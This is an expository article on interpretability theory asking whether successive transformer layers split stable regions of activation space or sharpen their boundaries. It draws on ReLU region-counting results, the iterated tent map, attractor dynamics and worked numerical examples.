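# Do Transformer Layers Split Regions of Activation Space or Sharpen Their Boundaries?

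## What is a region of activation space, and what would it mean for a layer to split or sharpen one?

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, predict the next piece of a text by passing vectors (long lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. Researchers can pause this computation partway, alter one vector, and then run the remaining layers. In trained models, most small alterations barely change the prediction, but at certain places an equally small alteration changes it abruptly. The space of possible vectors therefore behaves roughly like a set of flat regions with steep boundaries between them.

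It is less clear what each additional layer does to such regions. A layer could split a region in two, make an existing boundary steeper, or merge two regions by removing the boundary between them. Part of the difficulty is that the literature uses "region" for at least three different things.

### Layers, activations and patching

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture around this running vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token, and every block in every layer adds its output to it. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and it weights those positions with a softmax, a function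 that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The MLP block then transforms each position's vector separately, through a nonlinear hidden layer. For a vector h that enters a layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + W_out g(W_in h′)

Here W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and g is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit separately. The formulas omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block in modern models. An activation is the vector at one position after a given layer. It is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in OLMo-7B. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the activation at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

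Activation patching means overwriting an activation in the middle of a run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. One then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces some activations with the saved ones, and sees how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The inserted vector need not come from a real text. It can lie halfway between two real activations, or be a real one plus noise. By trying many such vectors, one can map how the rest of the network responds across the space.

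For a fixed prompt, a patching layer l and a later readout layer m, the function F(l,m) maps a vector x to an activation at layer m. To compute it, we insert x at the last position after layer l, run layers l+1 to m, and record the activation at the last position. The last position is convenient because attention only looks backwards, so a change there leaves every earlier position unchanged and the result depends only on x. The model also predicts the next token from this position.

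These maps compose. F(l,l) leaves x unchanged, and F(l,m+1) is F(l,m) followed by layer m+1. Layer m+1 receives only the output of F(l,m), so if F(l,m) sends two activations to exactly the same vector, no later layer can separate them.

### Three things called a region

Most of the mathematics concerns ReLU networks, which are simpler than transformers. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network passes a positive input through unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, every unit acts as a linear function, so the whole network computes one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A set of inputs on which that function stays the same is called a linear region, or polytope.

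*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. One of its examples, a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), has seven regions if one counts activation patterns but three if one counts distinct affine functions, because different patterns can yield the same function. So a claim that extra layers create more linear regions means little unless it specifies how the regions are counted.

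A decision region is the set of activations that lead to the same top predicted token. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives the condition for token j to beat token k at the end of the network as (w_j − w_k)·h + (b_j − b_k) ≥ 0, where h is the vector that enters the unembedding, and w and b are each token's weights and bias. Each competing token adds one such inequality, so the region is a convex cell with flat sides. The same region can be curved or in several separate pieces when traced back through the intervening layers to an earlier layer l. The output probabilities also don't have to be roughly constant within a decision region, so two activations in the same region may give the top token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3.

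A stable region is a set of activations within which small changes barely alter a later layer's activations or the model's output. In a plot of output change along a path through activation space, a stable region appears as a plateau, and the narrow zone between two plateaus is a boundary.

An invented one-dimensional case shows how far the three notions can diverge. Let the activation be a single number x between 0 and 10, and let the output be the score of the token "mat" minus the score of the token "sofa", the only two tokens. The output follows six straight segments:

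| x from … to | output from … to | slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −2.00 to −1.98 | 0.01 |
| 2 to 4 | −1.98 to −1.94 | 0.02 |
| 4 to 4.4 | −1.94 to 1.00 | about 7 |
| 4.4 to 7 | 1.00 to 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 7 to 7.4 | 1.03 to 3.00 | about 5 |
| 7.4 to 10 | 3.00 to 3.03 | 0.01 |

The graph has three nearly flat stretches separated by two steep rises. It has six linear regions, one for each straight segment, though the two on the lowest flat stretch are hard to tell apart by eye. It has two decision regions, because the output changes sign only once, on the first rise near x = 4.26. The three flat stretches are its stable regions. The rise at 7 separates two of these even though "mat" wins on both sides of it. At 2, the slope barely changes, but the kink is still a boundary between linear regions.

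### Why every stable region depends on a tolerance

A transformer's map F(l,m) is neither piecewise constant nor piecewise linear. A network of threshold units, which *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (2021) studies, computes an exactly piecewise-constant function because each unit outputs either 0 or 1. A network of ReLU units computes a piecewise-linear function. GPT-2 uses GELU units, which follow a smooth curve where a ReLU has a corner. The softmax in attention is also smooth, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity that varies with the input. Replacing the GELUs with ReLUs would therefore make the hidden layer of each MLP block piecewise linear, but not F(l,m).

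In a model like GPT-2, GELU, softmax and the usual form of layer normalisation are all analytic functions, meaning that a power series describes each of them near every point. Compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, and an analytic function that is exactly constant on some small ball is constant everywhere. So F(l,m) has no exactly flat region unless x has no effect anywhere. Strictly, it has no linear regions either, but researchers can still define a stand-in for the activation pattern. For example, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, counted a GELU unit as on when its output was above zero.

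Stable regions are only approximately flat, so defining them requires a tolerance for how much change still counts as flat. On the staircase, a tolerance of 0.1 gives three stable regions. A tolerance of 2.5 gives two, because it joins the upper two treads, whose heights differ by only about 2. With a tolerance of 0.04, the lowest tread no longer counts as one region, because it rises by 0.06 from end to end, and there is no natural place to divide it. The problem is worse on a steady ramp, which any tolerance divides at points that correspond to nothing in the function. A stable region therefore needs contrast as well as a tolerance. The output must change much less inside the region than it does over a step of the same length at the edge.

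Researchers have used quite different thresholds to decide where a plateau ends. For some of their measurements on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, placed the end where the altered prediction diverged from the original by more than 0.5 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, first tried a single threshold for all directions of change. But the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence, so a single threshold was either too high for some directions to reach or so low that others crossed it almost immediately. They instead set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half of the smaller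 of the two peak responses, and their results held when they halved or doubled it. Those results concern the shape of a plateau's edge, so they don't show that a count of regions would hold up under the same changes.

### Splitting, sharpening and merging

Fix the patching layer l and let the readout layer m grow. All the regions of F(l,m), F(l,m+1) and so on then lie in one and the same space, the space of activations after layer l, and one can lay them over each other like successive maps of the same country. (Moving the patching layer instead would change the space itself.) With a chosen tolerance, layer m+1 can do the following to the stable regions that it receives:

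- Splitting: two activations lie in one stable region of F(l,m) but in different stable regions of F(l,m+1). The later layer separates what the earlier layers had left nearly together.
- Merging: two activations lie in different stable regions of F(l,m) but in one stable region of F(l,m+1).
- Sharpening: the same activations stay together and the same ones stay apart, but the boundary between them becomes steeper and the regions beside it flatter.

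Experiments usually look for these along a path. Take real activations A and B after layer l, and let x(t) = A + t(B − A) run from A to B as t goes from 0 to 1. The relative change at layer m is

D_m(t) = ‖F(l,m)(x(t)) − F(l,m)(A)‖ / ‖F(l,m)(B) − F(l,m)(A)‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The division matters because activations differ in size from layer to layer, and without it a layer that merely doubled every vector would appear to steepen every boundary. D_m starts at 0 and ends at 1. Under sharpening, a rise that is already there becomes narrower and its flanks level out. Splitting puts a new rise into a stretch that used to be flat, and merging takes a rise away.

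Suppose another layer acts on the staircase. If the first riser now takes up 0.1 of the x-axis instead of 0.4, the layer has sharpened a boundary. If a new riser appears at x = 5.5, in the middle of a tread, the layer has split a region. If the riser at 7 vanishes, the layer has merged two regions. A single layer could do all three in different places and leave the number of regions unchanged. Counting regions at each layer is therefore not enough, and one also has to check which activations are in the same region.

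The tolerance can also determine whether a change counts as splitting or sharpening. For example, a curve might be level except for a single step of height 0.05, which the next layer enlarges to 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, there was one region before the layer and there are two after it, so the layer has split the region. With a tolerance of 0.01, there were already two regions, and the layer has only made the boundary between them steeper. Both descriptions are correct. A later layer can only separate what earlier layers left slightly apart, so every split looks like the growth of an earlier, smaller difference if the tolerance is small enough. The distinction is still useful, but only when results state their tolerance, and preferably when they hold over a range of tolerances.

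The question comes from work on training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that response curves steepened during training and named two possible causes, additional stable regions or better-defined boundaries between existing ones. Either would steepen a median over many pairs of prompts, since new regions would put a boundary between more of the pairs. The same two explanations are possible when comparing layers instead of training steps.

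### Why the answer matters for interpretability

The leading theory in interpretability research, as Heimersheim and Mendel summarise it, is that each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in a network's activation space, with only a few features active at a time. The natural reading is that the further an activation lies along the direction for "French", the more French the text is. Stable regions fit poorly with that reading, because moving an activation along a direction has almost no effect until it reaches a boundary, and then has a large one. This behaviour would fit a network that works with discrete states.

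Plateaus are still consistent with the theory that features are directions, since later layers could suppress small values along those directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead models the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a collection of locally linear regions, some confined to a few specific tokens and others spanning a broad theme. These regions group activations by where they lie rather than by what later layers do with them, so they need not coincide with stable regions.

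Whether activation space has stable regions matters most clearly in practice for steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. If the model's response is graded, a small vector has a small effect, and one can tune its strength. With stable regions, a small vector does almost nothing, and a slightly larger one may switch the model to a different state.

How far we can trust a measurement at a middle layer then depends on what later layers do to the boundaries. If they only sharpen them, the boundaries at the middle layer are already the final ones, and an edit that stays inside a region there will stay inside it at the output. If later layers split regions, an edit that stays inside one region at the middle layer can still change the prediction. If they merge regions, a researcher may find a clear distinction at the middle layer that makes no difference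 to the model's output.

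## How can stacking layers multiply regions?

Most of the theory about how depth affects regions comes from counting them in ReLU networks, where the problem is well defined, and in that theory an extra layer splits regions.

### One layer cuts the space, and the next cuts the pieces

A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b switches between off and on where w·x + b = 0. These points form a line if x has two coordinates, a plane if x has three, and a hyperplane in general. The hyperplanes of all the units in a layer cut the input space into cells, one for each activation pattern that occurs.

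With two inputs, each unit's boundary is a line. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the k-th line adds at most k regions. Sixteen units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 137 regions. For n units and d inputs, the maximum is C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d), where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Hyperplanes placed at random reach this maximum.

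A second-layer unit takes the first layer's output as its input. Inside one first-layer cell, that output is an affine function of x, so the unit again switches along a piece of a hyperplane. In a neighboring cell the affine function is different, and the switching surface continues at another angle. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these surfaces bent hyperplanes. For almost all weights, the surfaces bend only where they meet the switching surface of a unit in an earlier layer.

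The second layer's surfaces cut every first-layer cell that they pass through and leave the others whole. The earlier cuts all remain, because the activation pattern of the whole network includes the first layer's units as well as the second's. So the partition by activation pattern can't become coarser with depth. This is partly a result of how the regions are counted. If all the second layer's units are off over some area, the output is constant there, and, as Hanin and Rolnick point out, many activation regions merge into a single linear region. Adding a layer can therefore reduce the number of linear regions.

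How much finer can the partition get? Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a network with d inputs and L layers of n units each (n at least d) can reach at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

linear regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Take the same 16 units and two inputs as before, but in four layers of 4. The bound is then 2^(2×3) × (1 + 4 + 6) = 64 × 11 = 704, about five times the 137 that a single layer allows. No arrangement of 16 units can exceed 2^16 = 65,536, the number of possible on-off patterns.

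The proof works by folding. In each of the first three layers, two units fold the horizontal coordinate in half and the other two fold the vertical one, so that four squares land exactly on top of each other. After three layers, 64 squares of the input space lie on one square. The last layer draws four lines across it, dividing it into 11 pieces. Unfolding the square repeats these cuts in all 64 squares, just as snips in a folded sheet of paper make many holes. An earlier paper, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), already used the idea that a layer can map several input regions to the same activations. Its bound grew more slowly, by a factor of about n/d per layer, compared with (n/d)^d in the later bound.

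A deep ReLU network can have more linear regions than every shallow one of equal size only if it has more units than input dimensions (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*). With no more units than input dimensions, a single layer can already produce every on-off pattern, so stacking layers can't add any. A path between two activations has only one dimension, so networks easily meet this condition along it.

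### The tent map

The cleanest example of such splitting has a single input. Let T(x) = 1 − |2x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 1. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units are enough to build it:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

A second layer applies T to the first layer's output. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a whole tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) goes back from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) traces another. The graph of T(T(x)) therefore has two tents, each half as wide as the original, and four linear pieces. Each further layer splits every piece at its midpoint and keeps the existing kinks. After n layers there are 2^n pieces, each with slope 2^n or −2^n. For example, the inputs 0.20 and 0.21 become 0.40 and 0.42 after one layer, 0.80 and 0.84 after two, and 0.40 and 0.32 after three, so the gap between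 them grows from 0.01 to 0.08.

Each piece runs between 0 and 1 and so crosses the level 1/2 once, which makes 2^n crossings. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used these crossings to show that shallow networks need many more units to match deep ones. Each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one kink, so that layer would need at least 1,023 units to match the 1,024 pieces that ten tent layers produce with 20 units. In general, a ReLU network with m units in l layers divides a line into at most 2(2m/l)^l intervals on which it stays on one side of 1/2. The number of layers is in the exponent, while the number of units is only in the base. Telgarsky compares this with polynomials, where adding two never gives a degree above the larger one but composing them multiplies their degrees.

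A function with few crossings stays on one side of 1/2 while the iterated tent oscillates many times, so it is wrong about half the time. So for every k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but on which every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deep network needs only on the order of k² layers and units, and the average error is at least 1/32.

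The tent map only splits linear pieces, but it can both split and merge other kinds of region. T sends x and 1 − x to the same value, so the first layer permanently merges 0.2 with 0.8. This same folding multiplies the cuts made by later layers. The inputs where the output crosses 1/2 also move, from 1/4 and 3/4 after one layer to 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 after two. The inputs 0.2 and 0.3 lie on opposite sides of 1/2 after the first layer (at 0.4 and 0.6), but both reach 0.8 after the second. The number of decision regions nearly doubles with each layer, even though some pairs of inputs that were apart come together.

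### How much of this capacity do trained networks use?

These results concern the best possible choice of weights. Montúfar and colleagues note that small changes to such weights never reduce the number of regions, so random weights have some chance of reaching it, though the chance may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick looked at the average instead. For a ReLU network with N units, d inputs (N at least d) and random weights and biases, they proved that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any large enough cube, is at most

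(K·N)^d / d!

Depth can enter the formula only through the constant K, which depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster. At a standard initialisation, K stays bounded if the network is wide compared with its depth. Over the whole input space, their heuristic gives an average of at most about N^d/d! regions, which is also roughly the count for a single layer. For 16 units and two inputs, this is 128, whether the units are in one layer or four.

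The typical number is small because creating many patterns along a path requires a unit to turn on and off repeatedly, which rarely happens with random weights. The unit's input has to cross its threshold many times, either by swinging widely, which takes large gradients, or by making small swings in a range that happens to include the threshold. The tent map swings widely, with a slope that doubles at every layer. Hanin and Rolnick argue that both kinds of swing are hard for gradient descent to learn.

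Their theorem applies during training only if K stays bounded, which isn't guaranteed in advance, so they also measured the number of regions as networks trained. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near N²/2, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. Over 20 epochs (passes through the data), it dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. Even with corrupted or random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them, the count typically stayed comparable to its initial value.

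*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allows a more exact check on small networks by enumerating every linear region inside a chosen box. The program starts in one first-layer cell, uses linear programming to find which walls it can cross, moves into the neighbouring cells, and continues until it finds no new ones. It then repeats the search inside each cell for the next layer. A trained layer of 16 units had 43 regions in the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. A layer of this size normally has the maximum of 137 regions across the whole plane, so training here only determines how many of them reach into the square. Across widths of 16 to 64 units and two to five inputs, the counts were about 26% to 46% of the one-layer maximum.

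Wei and colleagues conclude that depth significantly boosts the number of regions, since with 16 units per layer and three inputs it rose from 1,077 with two layers to 10,524 with four. But they kept the width of each layer fixed, so the deeper networks also had more units. If we instead compare networks from their tables with the same total number of units, most of the advantage disappears:

| Total units | Arrangement | Regions, 3 inputs | Regions, 4 inputs |
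|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | one layer of 32 | 1,864 | 10,663 |
| 32 | two layers of 16 | 1,077 | 11,937 |
| 64 | one layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| 64 | two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| 64 | four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

The comparison is rough, because each figure is a single count and the stacked networks may have learned a different dataset from the one-layer ones. Still, the counts look much more like the depth-independent average than like exponential growth. With three inputs and four layers of 16 units, the folding construction can produce at least 1.36 billion regions.

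A network's behaviour depends on how finely it divides the space near its data. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, observe that standard training divides this space far less finely than the architecture allows. Within a region, the distance from a data point x to a unit's switching surface is |z(x)| / ‖a‖, where z is the unit's input before the ReLU and a is the gradient of z with respect to x. They prove that each extra surface through a small neighbourhood adds at least one region there. Their training method therefore penalises large |z| early on and relaxes the penalty later. On toy data, it produced more regions and better performance. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, it improved early accuracy, while final accuracy was comparable or slightly better. They counted regions exactly only on the toy data, so the ImageNet result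 doesn't show how much additional regions help a large network. A network can also shrink |z| without moving the surface, by scaling down a unit's weights and bias together.

### Each layer's cells as a power diagram

Another description of the same partitions shows how closely the regions depend on one another. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) proved that each layer divides its input space into a power diagram, a generalisation of the Voronoi diagram, in which every point belongs to the nearest of several centres. In a power diagram, each centre μ also has an offset r (the "radius"), and x belongs to the centre with the smallest ‖x − μ‖² − r.

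For a ReLU layer this follows from a little algebra. For any on-off pattern, let μ be the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, let β be the sum of their biases, and set r = 2β + ‖μ‖². Then

‖x − μ‖² − r = ‖x‖² − 2(μ·x + β)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every pattern, so the smallest value belongs to the pattern with the largest μ·x + β. That pattern's on-units are exactly those with positive input, because including a positive term raises the sum and including a negative one lowers it. So x lies in the power diagram cell for its own activation pattern. Sixteen units define 65,536 candidate centres, but with two inputs at most 137 of them have a cell.

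With several layers, the construction repeats inside each cell. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes the first layer as partitioning the input space and the second as partitioning the image of each resulting cell into its own power diagram. Balestriero and colleagues show that the whole network's partition results from this repeated subdivision. They also show that changing the slope or offset of a single unit moves the centres and radii of several regions, so training generally can't adjust one region without changing others, and a network with a million regions has far fewer than a million independently chosen pieces.

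Each centre is a sum of weight vectors and need not lie inside its own cell, so it may not be a prototype with similar inputs gathered around it. Nothing in the construction makes the output flat within a cell either, so the cells need not be stable regions.

### What carries over to transformers

If the MLP block of a transformer used ReLU units and no layer normalisation, the results about cuts would apply to it directly. The residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output, doesn't get in the way. Adding x to a piecewise-linear function of x creates no new kinks, and a residual block can still fold. On the interval from 0 to 1, the tent map is

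T(x) = x + ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

which is a residual connection plus two hidden units. In trained networks, residual connections even went along with more regions. Wei and colleagues trained networks on the two-moons dataset, two interleaved crescents of points in the plane, and counted 21,263 regions with four residual connections against 7,026 when they removed the connections.

Real transformers are not piecewise linear. Their GELU units replace the sharp cuts with gradual transitions, and neither layer normalisation nor attention is piecewise linear. This is true of attention even if softmax is replaced by hardmax, which gives all of a head's weight to the highest-scoring position. If only the vector x at the last position varies, and normalisation is left out, the scores for earlier positions are linear in x. The last position's score with itself is quadratic in x, since x supplies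 both sides of the product. Some of the boundaries between attending to one position and attending to another are therefore curved.

A transformer can nevertheless imitate a piecewise-linear network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) constructs transformers that imitate maxout networks. Each maxout unit outputs the largest of several affine functions, and ReLU networks are a special case. In the construction, the MLP blocks compute the affine functions and attention takes their maximum. With hardmax attention, the imitation is exact on any bounded set of inputs. With softmax it is approximate, because a softmax-weighted average of several numbers is close to their maximum only when the scores are multiplied by a large factor λ. For the numbers 1 and 0, the average is 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.99995 at λ = 10. An error of ε requires a λ on the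 order of 1/ε.

Three transformer layers can replace one maxout layer, so the exponential growth carries over. With four tokens and one output number per token, the lower bound given by Gu and colleagues is 67 linear regions for three layers and 3,283 for six, and every three further layers multiply it by 49. Here, a transformer "has" a region if it can approximate a function that has it. The regions lie in the space of whole input sequences, whereas patching experiments vary the activation at one position. The construction also uses hand-chosen weights and leaves out layer normalisation. Like the folding construction for ReLU networks, it shows what depth makes possible. ReLU networks typically have fewer regions than they could, which is a reason not to expect this growth in trained transformers.

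### Many linear pieces can give few outputs

Even an exact count of a trained transformer's linear regions would not determine how many different outputs it produces. Neighbouring linear regions may have almost the same slope, like the two on the lowest tread of the staircase. The residual network with 21,263 regions sorted its inputs into only two classes. In language models, too, Janiak and colleagues found stable regions that appear much larger than linear regions, so one stable region could contain a great many linear ones.

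A network can also have many linear and decision regions but no stable regions. After ten layers, the iterated tent map has 1,024 linear regions and, with a threshold at 1/2, 1,025 decision regions. Its slope has magnitude 1,024 everywhere except at the kinks, so it has no flat stretches and no boundaries steeper than their surroundings.

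## How can stacking layers sharpen a boundary without adding one?

The tent map multiplies regions because it folds the interval at every layer. A layer that doesn't fold can instead leave a boundary where it is and make it steeper.

### A map with two attractors

Let each layer apply the function

g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

to a single number x between 0 and 1. The table follows the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 through a stack of such layers. It also gives the slope of the whole stack, meaning how much the final output changes per unit change in the input.

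| Layers | Output for 0.4 | Output for 0.6 | Slope at 0.4 | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 2.41 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 | 2.28 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.21 | 11.4 |

The function g leaves the points 0, 1/2 and 1 fixed. Near each fixed point, each layer multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope of g at that point, where the slope is given by 6x(1 − x). The slope is zero at 0 and 1, so nearby points move toward them very quickly. At 1/2 it is 1.5, so nearby points move away.

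An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby states approach and stay close to when you apply the same rule repeatedly. Its basin is the set of starting points that end up there. Here 0 and 1 are attractors. The basin of 0 is everything below 1/2, the basin of 1 is everything above it, and 1/2 is the boundary.

The slope of a stack is the product of its layers' slopes, each taken at the value that layer receives. For an input of 1/2, every layer has a slope of 1.5, so the stack's slope is 1.5^n after n layers, or 5.1 after four and 58 after ten. The range of inputs over which the output climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 shrinks from 0.61 after one layer to 0.20 after four and 0.018 after ten. But g always increases, so a stack of copies of g does too. Its output therefore crosses 1/2 exactly once, at the same input for every depth, so the added layers sharpen the boundary without splitting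 either region.

At an input of 0.4, the slope first grows and then collapses, even though all the layers are identical. The input starts out on the rise, which narrows until 0.4 lies on the plateau beside it. So a researcher can't conclude that early and late layers do different things just because sensitivity at one activation goes up and then down with depth.

A ReLU network can sharpen as cheaply as it can fold. The function

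c(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x − 1/6) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 5/6)

is 0 up to x = 1/6, rises with slope 1.5, and is 1 from x = 5/6 onwards. It needs two hidden units, the same number as the tent map, so only the weights determine whether such a layer folds or sharpens.

"Attractor" fits an ordinary transformer only loosely, because each layer has its own weights. The term applies literally to looped language models, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes attractors in these models as regions that internal representations move towards. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that fixed points are common in practice, and that each layer of the block settles at its own fixed point, so the activations end up following a stable cycle. *Towards Looped Models Done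 Right, Part II* (2026) found that in a looped model called Huginn, tokens in the same text can settle after different numbers of repetitions, with little relation to their position.

For this settling to sharpen a boundary, there must be at least two attractors for the same context. If every starting activation approaches the same fixed point, there is only one basin, and repetition merges all the activations. The evidence for attractors in ordinary transformers is mixed. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that displaced activations tend to drift back towards their usual path, but *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) classed only 9 of 111 candidate critical directions in GPT-2 and Pythia models as attractors.

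### Folding can produce the same steepness

A lower version of the tent map rises with slope 1.5 up to x = 1/2 and falls with slope −1.5 after it. After four layers, its slope is 5.06 or −5.06 everywhere except at the kinks. Four layers of g also reach a slope of 5.06 at their steepest point. However, the four-layer tent map crosses the level 1/2 ten times, while four layers of g cross it only once. A researcher could therefore tell the two apart by counting crossings, but not by measuring only the maximum slope.

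*Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems* (Chatziafratis, Nagarajan and Panageas, 2020) proves that a function with many crossings between two heights must be steep somewhere. If a function's slope never exceeds L, it needs a horizontal distance of at least (q − p)/L to get from height p to height q. To fit N crossings into an interval of length 1, L must therefore be at least N(q − p). The converse is false, since g is steep without having many crossings.

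*Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy* (Bu, Zhang and Luo, 2020) relates both quantities to topological entropy, a standard measure of how complicated a repeated map becomes. For an interval map with finitely many rising and falling pieces, the entropy is the long-run growth rate of the number of pieces. It is also the growth rate of the total variation, the total distance the output moves up and down as x crosses the interval (unless that distance shrinks, in which case the entropy is zero). The growth rate of the maximum slope is at least the entropy. For the lower tent map, both rates are log₂ 1.5, about 0.58 per layer. For g, the slope grows at the same rate, but the entropy is zero because the output rises from 0 to 1 only once, however steep it gets.

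The finite-time Lyapunov exponent shows where the slope is large. It is the average logarithmic growth per layer of a small difference in the most stretched direction. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) applies it to deep classifiers, treating each one as a sequence of different maps. After six layers of g the exponent is 0.41 at x = 1/2 but −0.26 at x = 0.4, so a plot of it has a ridge at the boundary. For the lower tent map it is 0.41 everywhere except at the kinks, so there is no ridge. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) found ridges along the decision boundary in narrow networks trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. The ridges disappeared as the networks became wider, so a large network may not show them even where it has learned a boundary.

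None of these tools settles the question for stable regions, because a plateau can split without folding. The staircase from the first example is always increasing, so it has a single monotone piece, but it has three stable regions. Suppose four layers of g are followed by a different, increasing layer with steep rises at 0.05 and 0.5. The first four layers map the inputs 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.005 and 0.101. With a tolerance of 0.2, the two inputs are in one stable region after four layers, but the fifth layer puts them on different plateaus, with a new boundary near x = 0.37.

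Sharpening makes such a split harder. After six layers of g, these two inputs are only 0.0024 apart, so a later layer would need a slope of more than 400 to widen the gap to 1.

### Two boundaries that sharpen at different rates

A stack of identical layers that only sharpen boundaries can still appear to split a region partway up. Suppose the interval is extended so that x runs from 0 to 2. Each layer applies g between 0 and 1, as before. Between 1 and 2, it applies a weaker version, a weighted average of the current position within that interval (80%) and g's output (20%). The attractors are then at 0, 1 and 2, and the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.5. Each layer multiplies the slope at the first boundary by 1.5 and at the second by 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1.

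| Layers | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 1.5 | Boundaries with slope above 4 | Boundaries with slope above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 58 | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 657 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

Every layer here does the same thing, so whether a layer seems to split a region or sharpen a boundary again depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, an observer would count one boundary from the fourth layer to the fourteenth and two from the fifteenth, and might conclude that the fifteenth layer had split a region. With a cut-off of 1.2, the second boundary appears at the second layer, and everything after that looks like sharpening.

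The two readings still lead to different predictions. If a boundary has been growing at a steady rate, it appears in earlier layers as a faint rise in the same place. In the previous example, by contrast, the layers of g had been flattening the function around x = 0.37 relative to the main boundary, until the fifth layer reversed this. So tracking the slope at one place layer by layer distinguishes the readings better than finding the layer at which it passes a cut-off.

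A similar problem with tolerances arose in research on whether networks discard information as they train. Earlier studies estimated the mutual information between a network's input and a hidden layer, which is roughly how much the layer reveals about the input. They sorted each unit's output into bins and found that the estimate fell during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true mutual information could not have fallen. In a network without randomness whose activation functions are strictly increasing, it is infinite for continuous inputs and, for almost all weights, constant for a finite set of inputs. For a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the estimates approached the constant ln 4,096, about 8.3, as the bins became smaller. The fall in the binned estimates reflected a real change in the layer, where inputs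 of the same class clustered together until they fell into the same bins.

### Exactly constant regions can only merge

This ambiguity disappears when the tolerance is zero. With the context fixed and the last position patched, layer m+1 receives only the output of F(l,m), so if F(l,m) sends two activations to the same vector, they also share a vector at every later layer. Regions on which the map is exactly constant can therefore merge with depth but never split.

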